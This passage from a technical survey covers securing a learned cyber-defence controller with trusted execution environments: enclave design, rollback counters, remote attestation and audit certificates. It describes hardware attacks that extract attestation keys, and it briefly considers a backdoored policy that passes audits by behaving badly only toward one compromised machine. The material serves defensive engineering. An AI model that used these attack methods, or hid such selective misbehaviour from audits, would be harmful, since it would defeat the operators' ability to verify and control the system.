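Researchers have studied the timing of small controllers less. In *On Securing Cloud-Hosted Cyber-Physical Systems Using Trusted Execution Environments*, Naseri, Lucia and colleagues (2021) tested one that regulates the water in four linked tanks. The controller is linear rather than learned. It estimates the water levels from two sensors and uses a fixed formula to set the voltage of two pumps. The sensors encrypt their readings. The enclave checks and decrypts each reading, calculates the voltages and encrypts them for the pumps, so the cloud operator handles only ciphertext.

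Naseri and colleagues report about 905 microseconds of processor time per cycle in the enclave and 479 outside it. Their breakdown suggests that something other than the enclave causes this nearly twofold difference.

| Operation | Time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Controller calculation | 466.7 |
| Encryption | 1.8 |
| Decryption | 1.4 |
| Enclave exit and return used for timing | 435.4 |
| Total | 905.3 |

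The timing function was outside the enclave, so each measurement included the time needed to leave the enclave and return. That extra time accounts for almost all of the apparent slowdown. Without it, the total is 469.9 microseconds, slightly less than the controller took outside the enclave.

A working controller would still have to enter and leave the enclave in every cycle, so part of this overhead is real. But 435 microseconds is probably far too high for a typical crossing. Paladi, Karlsson and Elbashir (2018), in *Trust Anchors in Software Defined Networks*, timed the simplest calls into an SGX enclave on a laptop at under 5 microseconds. Even the full 905 microseconds would take up less than 1% of the tank controller's 100-millisecond sampling period. Creating the enclave took another 8.4 milliseconds, but this happens only once.

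The result suggests that SGX would not noticeably slow a small learned policy that makes a decision every few seconds, but this is an inference from a different kind of controller. Naseri and colleagues did not test a neural network or a high volume of security alerts, and none of the enclave studies discussed here evaluates a learned cyber-defence controller.

### Deciding what goes inside

A cyber-defence controller can use the same data flow as the water-tank controller. The table shows how to divide a controller like the one in the Swedish range, with the aim of preventing an administrator of its host from choosing or altering a command.

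| Part | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Observation decoding | Inside | Otherwise the administrator can delete or invent facts before the policy receives them |
| Weights | Inside; encrypted on disk | A copy would allow private rehearsal, and a change would alter the defence |
| Inference and choice of action | Inside | Changing either one changes the command |
| Command signing and keys | Inside | Executors need to know that the command came from the enclave |
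| Saved state | Inside while in use; encrypted on disk | The policy's next decision depends on it |
| Network connections, disk and scheduling | Outside | The enclave has to rely on the host for these services, but they need to handle only ciphertext |
| Sensors and executors | On other machines | They need their own keys, and executors must check signatures |

Moving only the model into the enclave would achieve very little. If the executors still accepted commands from the Wazuh server, an administrator could bypass the enclave by using the server's command interface. Each executor therefore has to verify the enclave's signature itself. The signature should cover the action, the target and a number that never repeats, so that nobody can redirect an old command or send it again.

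Incoming alerts need the same treatment. If a central server compares log entries with detection rules outside the enclave, its administrator can suppress a match. Moving that step inside puts a large event-processing program in the enclave, and that program reads text from every machine on the network. The sensors could instead match the rules and sign the results, but an intruder on a monitored machine may be able to interfere with its sensor.

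Paladi and colleagues chose a much smaller enclave for virtual switches, which are programs that direct traffic between virtual machines. They put only the keys and encrypted sessions for talking to the network's controller inside SGX, arguing that moving a whole application there exposes more code to attack. The enclave added about 0.33 milliseconds to the first packet of a connection, which the switch has to send to the controller, plus a smaller amount that grew with packet size. Processor use at 500 packets a second rose from 25% to 61%, largely because of the repeated crossings into and out of the enclave. The test ran on a dual-core laptop, so a server would probably perform better. A cyber-defence controller can reduce the number of crossings by passing in one batch of alerts per decision instead of one alert at a time.

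A learned controller's inference and command signing should run in the same enclave, and the signing function should accept commands only from the inference code. If the enclave held only the signing key, an administrator who controlled the software outside it could not copy the key, but could submit their own command and receive a valid signature.

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) argues for leaving the controller outside the enclave and protecting a check on its output. It uses ARM TrustZone, which divides a processor into a secure and a non-secure state. It argues that putting the whole controller in the secure state would make the trusted code complex and hard to verify, especially if the controller used machine learning. Every update would also need a way to change protected memory, which would give attackers another way in.

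Their example is a car's anti-lock brakes. The controller tries to bring wheel slip, a measure of skidding, to a target value. The protected check accepts a slip at time t only if it lies within

target ± e^(−ω_n ξ t)

where ω_n and ξ describe how quickly and smoothly a sound controller would settle. The permitted error shrinks with time, so a persistent deviation eventually breaks the limit, and a backup controller takes over. In a simulated stop from 126 km/h, the most severe attack lengthened the braking distance from 62.87 to 90.68 metres. With CyFence it was 63.87 metres. The check took 27 or 502 microseconds, depending on whether the software looked up the bounds in a table or calculated them, and the brakes' deadline was 5 milliseconds.

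A network has no comparable equation for a good defence. Isolating thirty machines may be right during one attack and disastrous on another day. A shield, a separate check that rejects commands beyond a stated limit, could cap the number of machines isolated per hour. It would not detect a policy that deliberately ignored one compromised machine, because that policy would never exceed the limit. CyFence also assumes its sensor data is genuine.

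Still, Longari and colleagues have a point about size. An enclave around the policy stops an administrator from changing it, but does not help if the policy was already bad when it arrived. A small protected check limits the damage such a policy can do. A cautious design would put the policy and the check in separate enclaves, each with its own signing key, so that a flaw in the larger program would not expose the check. Executors would then require both signatures.

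TruSDN protects the virtual switches that carry out a network controller's commands. Paladi and Gehrmann put the switches and their traffic rules in SGX enclaves, and the controller gives a switch its keys only after checking the enclave's measurement. This prevents an administrator of the switch's host from rewriting its rules undetected. The controller runs outside any enclave, on a computer that the design assumes is fully trustworthy, so TruSDN does not protect the central point of failure. In tests, the mean delay for the first packet of a connection rose from 3.48 to 5.37 milliseconds, mainly because the controller had to create and distribute a new key. These timings are only estimates because Paladi and Gehrmann used a software emulator, as SGX machines were not yet publicly available.

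### Saved state and rollback

An enclave's memory disappears when the computer restarts, so a controller that must remember which machines it isolated has to save its state on a disk that the administrator controls. The usual method is sealing, in which the enclave encrypts the data with a key that the processor derives from a secret in the chip and the enclave's identity. If that identity is the exact measurement, altered code cannot open the file, but neither can a legitimate new version. SGX can use the developer's signing identity instead, which lets new versions read old files, but the design must then prevent older, flawed versions from reading the files too.

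Sealing shows whether somebody has altered a file, but not whether the file is the latest one. Suppose the controller saves state 40, then discovers that the host named "files" is compromised, isolates it and saves state 41. The administrator stops the enclave, puts back the file for state 40 and restarts it. That file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so the controller resumes with no record of the compromise. The page table in SEV-SNP does not prevent this, because it protects memory while the virtual machine runs, not files on disk.

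A rollback counter closes this gap. The counter can only increase, and it is stored where the administrator cannot reset it. Before each save, the enclave raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. After a restart, it accepts the file only if the two numbers match. In the example, the counter is at 41 and the restored file contains 40, so the enclave rejects the file. Naseri and colleagues suggest using SGX's own counter for controllers that store data, though their experiment did not need it. Quoc and colleagues instead track changes to the data with an auditing service, which runs in another enclave or on a server that the user controls.

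A counter also makes crashes harder to handle. If the power fails after the counter goes up but before the new file reaches the disk, the file on disk is one step behind the counter, as it would be after an attack. Accepting that file would allow rollback by one step, but rejecting it leaves the controller without its saved state. It is safer to reject the file and rebuild the state from the executors' records of current blocks and the sensors' recent alerts. An administrator can cause this failure by cutting the power at the right moment, so operators should rehearse the recovery.

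The weights need the same protection. An old policy file can carry a valid signature and still contain a weakness that retraining has since removed. Recording the lowest acceptable policy version alongside the counter prevents an administrator from restoring that file.

### What the host can still do

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an enclave runs only when the host gives it processor time, so an administrator who cannot corrupt a defence controller can still stop it from running. SEV-SNP does not guarantee availability, and Asad and colleagues point out that no design can do so against someone who controls the power switch. TruSDN and secureTF also exclude denial of service.

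Pausing the enclave at the right moment could be harder to notice than shutting it down. The host cannot read the encrypted alerts, but it can see when they arrive and which machine sent them. An intruder with administrator rights could suspend the enclave as soon as a particular server sent an alert, steal the data and then let the enclave continue. Expiry times on commands would stop executors from acting on stale decisions, but the enclave needs a reliable clock to set them, and the host often supplies the time. Recent AMD processors can give a virtual machine a clock that the hypervisor cannot alter. Numbering the alerts reveals a missing one only when a later alert arrives.

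Control engineers face a similar problem when they move calculations to the cloud. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) concludes that fast, safety-critical control should usually stay on or near the equipment, with a tested local fallback for when the remote service is late or unavailable. By the same reasoning, executors in cyber defence need a default that still offers some protection when signed commands stop arriving.

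Bugs inside an enclave remain exploitable. The decoder reads log entries that an attacker may have partly written, such as a user name or a web address. If an entry triggers a memory error, an attacker on an ordinary office computer could gain control inside the enclave without administrator access to its host, then read the weights and sign commands. Attestation would still report the original measurement, because that measurement is taken when the code is loaded. The enclave's isolation would also hide the intruder from security software on the host. A small decoder written in a memory-safe language reduces this risk, while a full operating system inside a confidential virtual machine increases it.

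The enclave also depends on the host's operating system, which may return false results. For example, if the enclave requests a buffer in ordinary memory, the operating system might return an address inside the enclave. Code that used this address without checking it could overwrite the policy's weights. Researchers call such manipulations Iago attacks. In secureTF, a protective layer checks addresses and sizes before the application uses them, and encrypts files and network traffic.

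Such checks catch impossible answers but miss plausible false ones. The operating system can falsely report that a connection has failed or that no saved state exists. A controller that accepted the second report would restart with no record of the intrusions it had found, unless it detected that its rollback counter was above zero. The enclave also has no independent view of the network. If an intruder takes over a monitored machine and uses its key to sign a false alert, the enclave can verify which machine the alert came from but not whether it is true.

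## Remote attestation of the controller, its model and its agents

An executor can check the signature on a command, but the signature only identifies the key that made it. The key might belong to an approved controller inside an enclave, or an administrator might have generated it on an ordinary server. Remote attestation lets the executor tell these cases apart. Before any executor trusts the key, another computer compares the controller's signed evidence with known-good measurements, called reference values.

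### The roles

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational document. It defines roles and the information that passes between them, but does not specify a message format.

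| Role | Task | In a cyber-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave or virtual machine that runs the controller |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | A separate service that the network's owner runs |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide whether to cooperate | Each executor, and the server that holds the key to the weights |
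| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known-good measurements | Whoever builds the code and trains the policy |

An executor could act as its own verifier, but it would then have to read each chip maker's evidence format and keep its own list of acceptable measurements. That would be demanding for a device such as a network switch. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for distributing reference values, describes it as unrealistic to expect this of every relying party.

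The verifier's result can reach an executor by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the controller sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to each executor. In the background-check model, the controller sends its evidence to the executor, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. With 1,000 executors, the passport model needs one appraisal, while the background-check model may need 1,000. A passport also remains usable for a while if the verifier goes offline, but an executor may accept a result that the verifier would no longer issue.

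### The exchange, step by step

Suppose the controller runs in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and its owner has recorded the measurement of the approved image and stored the encrypted weights on disk.

1. The processor measures the image as it loads. Once running, the controller generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
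3. The controller requests a report from the chip's security processor and supplies H(nonce ‖ public key), where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two strings of data end to end. The security processor adds the measurement, firmware versions and security settings, and signs the whole report.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to AMD's root key. It recomputes the hash from the nonce and public key, and compares the measurement with the reference value. It also rejects outdated firmware and any virtual machine that permits debugging.
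5. If every check succeeds, the server that holds the weight key encrypts it with the controller's public key, so that only this controller can decrypt it.
6. The controller decrypts and hashes the weights. It then obtains a second report, with a new nonce, that also covers the weight hash and the policy version.
7. The verifier checks this report and signs a result for the executors. The result names the controller's public key, its code hash, its weight hash and its version.

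The second report is necessary because the launch measurement excludes anything the virtual machine loads after starting, as Asad and colleagues explain. The processor never hashes the weights itself. The verifier can trust the weight hash only because it has already checked the code that calculated it.

Including the public key in the report ties the evidence to one connection. Without the key, a dishonest administrator could run a genuine controller in one virtual machine and a malicious program beside it. The malicious program could forward the verifier's nonce to the genuine controller and return the resulting report as its own. With the key included, the report covers only the genuine controller's key. The malicious program does not have the matching private key, so it cannot decrypt the weight key or sign a command that an executor would accept.

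The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old report, but it does not guarantee that everything in a new report is recent. Birkholz and colleagues give a test that accounts for both delays:

(t_check − t_nonce) + (t_report − t_value) < limit

The first bracket is the time between sending the nonce and checking the report. The second is the age of a measured value when the hardware signed the report. If the controller hashed its weights at 09:00 and answers a nonce within two seconds at 15:00, the report is at most two seconds old, but the weight hash is six hours old. The report would not show a change made to the weights in memory at noon. The verifier also has to trust the controller's code to report the second delay accurately.

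Timestamps can replace nonces if the controller has a reliable clock, which many enclaves lack.

### Measurement chains

Many servers and network devices do this job with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs them. According to Intel's *TPM Event Logs*, a TPM has 24 registers for measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the only permitted operation, called extending:

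new register = H(old register ‖ measurement)

The start-up sequence uses this operation repeatedly. Firmware hashes the boot loader, extends a register with the hash and then starts the boot loader. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can do it for the controller. Each program therefore enters the record before it runs.

The final value depends on the order in which programs load as well as their contents. As a simplified example, suppose the hash is replaced with 3 × old + measurement, starting from 0, and two programs have measurements 5 and 7. Loading 5 and then 7 gives 3 × 5 + 7 = 22, while loading 7 and then 5 gives 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. The order matters because a program that starts before a security monitor can act unobserved, even if both files are genuine.

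Chaining also stops a malicious program from deleting its own entry. The program would have to find an input that turned the current register value into the expected one, and there is no known practical way to do that with a real hash. If the register held a simple sum instead, malware with measurement 9 could add −9 and restore the expected total.

SEV-SNP builds its launch measurement in a similar way. For each page, the security processor hashes the previous result together with the page's contents, address, type and permissions. Asad and colleagues note that loading the same code at a different address therefore gives a different measurement.

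A TPM relies on other software to give it measurements and does not inspect anything itself. No lower layer measures the firmware that takes the first measurement, so that firmware is part of the root of trust, which is assumed to be correct.

It is also hard to tell from a register value alone which programs were measured, so the machine keeps a log of the measurements. The verifier repeats the extensions in the log and checks that the result matches the value the TPM signed. On Linux, the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the log after start-up by hashing files as programs open them. Because the order can vary from one start to the next, the final register has no single reference value. The verifier therefore uses the register to authenticate the log, then compares each logged hash with a list of approved hashes.

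New entries can arrive while the verifier is collecting this evidence. The documentation page *IMA Event Log* explains that Linux writes each entry to the log before extending the register, so the log may have extra entries at the end but never lacks one that the register reflects. The verifier replays entries until the result matches the reported register value and treats any later entries as unconfirmed.

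### Three starts and one executor

Birkholz and colleagues describe a use case close to automated defence, in which dangerous equipment accepts commands only from software that has passed attestation. The same rule can protect the executors of a learned controller.

Suppose the owner signs a manifest, a file that lists the code hash, weight hash and version number, for every release. The executor stores the owner's public key, the verifier's public key and the lowest version it will accept, currently 12. It carries out a controller's commands only if both hashes in the verifier's result match a signed manifest whose version is at least 12. The hashes in the table are shortened and invented.

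| Start | Code hash: manifest / evidence | Weight hash: manifest / evidence | Version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3fa1 / 3fa1 | 88d0 / 88d0 | 12 | Accept |
| Altered weights | 3fa1 / 3fa1 | 88d0 / e90b | 12 | Reject |
| Old genuine release | 3fa1 / 3fa1 | 52c7 / 52c7 | 11 | Reject |

In the start without tampering, all the checked values match, so the executor opens an encrypted connection using the public key in the verifier's result. It accepts commands over this connection until the result expires.

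In the altered start, an attacker has changed a few weights so that the policy ignores one server. Good file encryption would normally expose the change, but this attacker has also stolen the file's key. The unmodified code hashes the altered weights and gets e90b. The attacker could change the code to report 88d0, but that would change the code hash. Editing the report would invalidate the chip's signature, and editing the manifest would invalidate the owner's.

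In the old start, an administrator has restored release 11, which has a weakness that retraining later removed. Every hash and signature is genuine, so the executor can refuse the release only because of its version number. The manifest has to bind the version number to the weight hash, or the administrator could relabel the old file as version 12.

The version rule depends on the executor's memory, so an executor that was switched off when release 12 arrived may still accept version 11. The verifier should therefore enforce the minimum version too. Results that the verifier signed before the change also remain valid until they expire. With a ten-minute lifetime and the Swedish range's 30-second cycle, a withdrawn controller could make about 20 more decisions.

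Firmware can also be rolled back to an older version. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware should be unable to sign as if it were new. But an attacker who steals the secrets behind these keys can forge evidence for any software. Researchers have done this on early SEV-SNP processors.

The owner should also restrict which machines may run the controller. Any genuine AMD server could load the approved image and pass the checks above, including one in an attacker's possession, and the attacker could probe the hardware after it received the weight key. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a manufacturer's endorsement is not enough to authorise a particular device. AMD's usual signing certificate identifies the individual chip, so the owner can keep a list of approved chips. Some cloud providers use an alternative certificate that hides the chip's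 identity, so their customers need another way to identify the machine.

### Checking the sensors and executors

A controller can run approved code and still make bad decisions if its sensors are corrupt, and its commands have no effect if an altered executor doesn't carry them out. Attestation therefore also needs to cover the sensors and executors, with the controller as the relying party.

Paladi and colleagues built such a check for software-defined networks. The controller accepted connections only from network applications that held a certificate from an authority that had inspected their machines. The authority sent a nonce, and the application collected a signed copy of the TPM's registers and the IMA log. An enclave on the same machine generated the application's private key. If the measurements matched known-good configurations, the authority signed a certificate for that key.

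The check took an average of 0.69 seconds over 1,000 runs. The TPM took 0.33 seconds to sign the registers, and generating the key took about as long. A defence controller could reasonably run the check when a sensor starts and again at intervals, but running it before every alert would be harder to justify. If 1,000 machines each repeated the check once an hour, the verifier would receive one request every 3.6 seconds on average.

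*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes a workflow for attesting the firmware and installed software of routers and switches. A large router may contain several computers, each with its own software. In Birkholz and colleagues' design, one computer collects the others' evidence and sends it to the verifier, because attesting the main unit alone would not detect a corrupt line card.

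Sending a separate nonce to every machine becomes cumbersome on a large network. A central service can instead broadcast a new identifier at intervals, and every machine includes the latest one in its evidence. This saves messages, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts to a verifier can make evidence from before a break-in look current.

It would be safer for the controller to treat a failed attestation or a missing report as an observation than to discard alerts from the affected machine. If it discarded them, an intruder could silence a sensor by altering one measured file. The policy's training would have to include such failures, because machines also fail attestation after ordinary software updates.

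Some malware blocks restarts so that the machine cannot receive a fix. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. The timer could recover an executor that no longer obeys commands. But if every executor had one, an attacker who disabled the verifier could make them all restart.

Even a sensor that passes attestation can forward a log entry that an intruder wrote.

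### When the model runs on a provider's computers

A language-model controller often sends its observations to an outside provider, sometimes through a router. Here, a router is a gateway service that manages accounts with several model providers and forwards requests to them. It decrypts the traffic, so its operator can read the network's alerts and change the model's replies. For example, the operator could change a command to isolate an infected server into a command to isolate the mail server. The operator could also make the change only when the text mentioned a particular machine, so that routine tests would not detect it.

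Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, moved the part of a router that handles the text into an enclave and left accounts and billing outside. The client checks the enclave's measurement and connection key before sending any text. The code in the enclave is 851 lines long and adds about 6 milliseconds per request. Four kinds of attack that worked against an ordinary router failed against this one.

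The design assumes that the provider and its model are honest, and the provider attests nothing. A cyber-defence system that used the design could verify that a reply came unaltered from the provider's address, but not which weights produced it. The executor in the earlier example would have no weight hash to check unless the provider offered attestation for its own servers.

### Identity, behaviour and retraining

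Attestation, like the hashes and signatures it relies on, only identifies code and weights. Asad and colleagues point out that an image with a back door still produces a valid report. The reference values are therefore only as trustworthy as the inspection of the code and weights they identify.

For ordinary code, reproducible builds make that inspection useful. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent reviewer can then read the source, build it and confirm that the result has the measurement the vendor published. Without this check, the enclave may be running a different program from the one the reviewer approved. A public log that only allows additions can also make it harder for a vendor to secretly give one customer a special version.

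Xie and colleagues tested whether software could share the auditing work. They planted ten violations of their router's security rules and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten. The trial was small, the program was short, and the researchers had chosen the faults themselves, so it is weak evidence about auditing a controller that runs on a full operating system with a database and an event-processing system.

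Reproducible builds help much less with weights than with code. Training on graphics processors often gives slightly different numbers on each run, so rerunning the same training may not reproduce the hash. Even an exact match would show only that the training procedure produced the file, not whether the training data contained poisoned examples.

Each retraining also changes the policy's hash, so the executors will reject the new policy until somebody approves it. An operator who retrains once a month can test the policy, have two people sign the manifest and then distribute it. During the change, some executors may need to accept both versions, and while they do, rollback to the old one will work.

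This procedure fails for a controller that learns while it defends, as Du and Kiekintveld's did. A policy that changed its weights at every 5-second poll would produce 17,280 new hashes a day. The operator could let a copy learn instead and approve it at intervals, which would slow adaptation. Alternatively, the verifier could approve the training code and starting weights, and accept whatever weights result. Executors would then have evidence of how the policy had learned, but an intruder on the network could still influence what it learned. Traffic filters that a controller writes while running pose a similar problem, because nobody can prepare a reference value for code that does not yet exist.

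### The verifier as a central target

The executors now depend on the verifier and the service that signs manifests. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change reference values or the rules for judging evidence defeats the whole process. An attacker with access to both services could add the hash of a malicious controller to the approved list. Every executor would then carry out that controller's commands, because the enclave, the evidence and all the signatures would be genuine.

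Still, the verifier should be easier to protect than the controller because it is a smaller program, changes less often, and does not have to interpret log text from every machine on the network. The owner can run it in its own enclave and make executors check its evidence before they accept its results. The verifier then needs reference values too, so the chain of checks eventually ends at a key that the owner installed in each executor by other means.

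The owner could also run three verifiers and require any two to agree. If an attacker compromises each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of controlling at least two is

3p² − 2p³

For p = 1%, this is about 3 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single verifier. The same formula gives the chance that too few verifiers are working if each is offline 1% of the time. The calculation overstates the benefit if all three run the same software, and is invalid if they all take reference values from one compromised signing service. That service therefore needs the strictest protection. It is needed only when a release changes, so the owner can keep its key offline and require two people to use it.

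An attacker may prefer to stop the verifier from responding. The controller then cannot renew its attestation result, and when the old result expires, the executors stop accepting the controller's commands even though it is working correctly. Giving results a longer lifetime allows the owner more time to restore the verifier, but it also keeps a controller that the owner has withdrawn in use for longer. An owner who expects retraining to fix serious weaknesses should choose a short lifetime and invest in keeping the verifiers available.

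### Attesting properties instead of hashes

An executor's owner cares less about a policy's exact hash than about whether the policy is safe to obey. Property-based attestation is meant to establish this directly. In early versions, from the 2000s, a trusted organisation inspected a configuration and certified that it had a certain property, and the verifier accepted any configuration with the right certificate. Somebody still had to inspect the code, which a vendor with trade secrets might refuse to allow, and the certificate did not prove that any inspection had happened.

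Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes replacing the inspector with a program in an enclave. The vendor gives its secret source code to two publicly inspectable programs. The building program compiles the code and produces a hardware-signed certificate for

(source hash, build settings hash, measurement of the finished program)

The auditing program examines the same source with tools such as security scanners, automated tests or proof checkers. Its certificate covers

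(source hash, build settings hash, hash of any private supporting material, audit settings, verdict)

A verifier first attests the running program in the usual way and obtains its measurement. It then checks that the build certificate contains this measurement and that both certificates contain the same source hash and build settings hash. If both checks pass, the verifier can conclude that the running program came from source code that received the stated verdict, without seeing the source or the finished program.

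Weights do not need a building program. The auditing program tests the weight file and issues a certificate that links the file's hash to a score. In Imamura's example, the score measures a language model's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The running server hashes the weights it has loaded and includes the hash in its evidence, so the verifier can match the weights to the certificate.

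The same method could ease the retraining problem. An auditing program could run each new policy through a fixed set of simulated attacks and certify its average harm. Executors would accept any weights whose certificate met a stated limit, so nobody would have to approve each hash by hand. Imamura does not test a defence policy, so this extends the proposal.

The audit would be only as good as its simulated attacks. A policy that behaved well except when one particular machine showed signs of compromise would pass unless the test included that case. The proposal also makes the audit settings public, so a vendor could train the policy to do well on the published test and neglect everything else.

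A vendor can also repeat an audit and present only the best certificate. If an unsafe policy passes a randomised test 5% of the time, the chance that it passes at least once in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Imamura acknowledges this kind of selection and recommends that the relying party prescribe the audit settings. For a randomised test, those settings should include the random seeds and the number of runs.

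The relying party still has to trust the chip maker, the hardware and the tools inside the two programs. If a compiler secretly inserted a back door, the certificate would still be valid. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the programs, because a vendor with physical access to the machine might extract its signing key. If the chip maker withdraws support for a flawed firmware version, certificates from machines that ran it stop being valid, and the vendor has to repeat the work. An audit of the source code may miss libraries that the program loads from the machine where it runs.

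Imamura, of the Japanese company Acompany, has so far built only part of the system. The prototype runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script inside SGX and produces a signed certificate of the results. It does not include the building program, the verifier's final comparison or an audit of model weights.

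## Attacks on the hardware that enclaves and attestation rely on

A verifier accepts a controller's evidence because the signature on it traces back to the chip maker, but the verifier cannot examine the hardware that made the signature. That hardware, with its firmware and keys, is the root of trust, and every guarantee about the controller depends on the root of trust working correctly.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the root of trust on an AMD server. A secure processor inside the main chip starts first and runs AMD's code from read-only memory. That code loads the updatable firmware and reads a 32-byte secret, the root seed, from fuses, which are tiny links that can each be burned once to store a bit permanently. The chip uses this seed to derive the key that signs its attestation reports. The secure processor also manages the keys that encrypt each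 virtual machine's memory, so an attacker who controls it threatens both the learned controller's isolation and the evidence of that isolation.

On Intel servers, attestation evidence depends directly on enclave isolation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX and TDX both rely on one Intel-signed enclave, which holds the key that certifies a server's other attestation keys. Anyone who can read that enclave's memory can sign evidence for software that runs without protection.

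### Why encrypted memory leaks

The servers in these attacks encrypt memory deterministically, so the result depends only on the key, the address and the content:

ciphertext = E(key, address, plaintext)

While the encryption key stays the same, equal plaintexts at the same address give equal ciphertexts. Suppose a controller uses one block of memory to record whether it has isolated the mail server. Someone watching that block sees one ciphertext, then a different one, then the first again. They cannot decrypt either value, but they can tell when the controller changed its decision and when it changed back. If they match a ciphertext to an event they can observe, such as the mail server going offline, they can read the record from then on. Cryptographic keys can leak in the same way when the code that uses them repeatedly handles recognisable values.

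Deterministic encryption also allows replay, because an old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its original address. SEV-SNP's page table stops the hypervisor from replaying old data, but it does not stop a device attached to the wires between the processor and the memory from doing so.

Earlier versions of SGX, on desktop processors, protected memory against alteration and replay. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel dropped this protection on servers to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. A language model needs the extra memory, but a half-megabyte defence policy does not, and its operator still gets the weaker encryption.

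### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Both work on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. The WireTap researchers then extended their work to DDR5, the current generation, in TEE.fail.

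| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon processors | An interposer made from second-hand electronics | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | An interposer costing less than €50 | The ability to read and alter SGX memory, and to corrupt or replay encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5 | Equipment costing less than $1,000, and control of the operating system's kernel | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, signing keys from software in a confidential virtual machine |

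The attacks take little time once the equipment is in place. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes, and *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account that TEE.fail takes three minutes. Earlier research put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs with tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser.

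Battering RAM also defeated AMD's fix for an earlier attack, BadRAM. In 2024, the Leuven group used BadRAM to show that a memory module could misreport its size and so give an attacker a second route to protected data. AMD added a check at start-up, and Asad and colleagues note that attestation reports now show whether that check has run. The server still passes the check because Battering RAM redirects memory accesses only after start-up. KU Leuven concludes that the underlying hardware remains exposed despite the software fixes.

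TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from an Intel server that Intel's service rated "UpToDate", so a verifier that required current firmware would still have accepted the server. They then used the key to sign reports for software that ran outside any enclave.

They also used the forged Intel evidence to get around NVIDIA's confidential mode, presenting genuine GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. One application they tested, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while its workload ran unprotected. An operator with a language-model controller could therefore see valid reports for both the processor and the GPU while the provider read every alert.

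Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These keys are not the chip's attestation key, but a defence controller holds a similar signing key to sign its commands. An attacker with the controller's key could order machines to go offline without forging any attestation evidence.

### What the vendors replied

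Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise. Intel says it stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and will not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It took the same position on DDR5 in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published on 28 October. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day.

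Intel recommends an integrity mode that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It is available on 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Battering RAM affects 3rd-generation ones, so the owner of a vulnerable server would have to replace the server to use the mode. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that no update can change the encryption engine in current processors.

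Asad and colleagues think the attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model, because whoever houses a machine has to protect it. Chuang and colleagues object that many users choose enclaves to avoid trusting whoever houses the machine. Some blockchain networks, for example, admit any computer with valid evidence, wherever it is. Excluding physical access, as the vendors do, is reasonable for a guarded data centre. But the equipment is cheap, so an operator can no longer count on its cost to deter an attacker who can reach the machine.

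### A root seed extracted by software

Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, needs no interposer. The attacker needs administrator control of the host and a way to replace its firmware. On many servers, the attacker can replace the firmware through the management controller, a small computer for remote maintenance. Shen and Qin tested the attack on EPYC 7413 processors and obtained the root seed.

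The signing key depends on the firmware's security version v, a number between 0 and 255. In simplified form, the chip derives the key from

seed_v = H^(255−v)(root seed)

where H^(n) means applying a hash function n times. Version 3 uses 252 hashes and version 4 uses 251. Software that knows the seed for version 4 can hash it once more to get the seed for version 3, but a thief with the seed for version 3 cannot work backwards to version 4. Someone who holds the root seed can calculate every version, including those that AMD has not yet released. A verifier that raises its minimum version therefore gains no protection against this thief.

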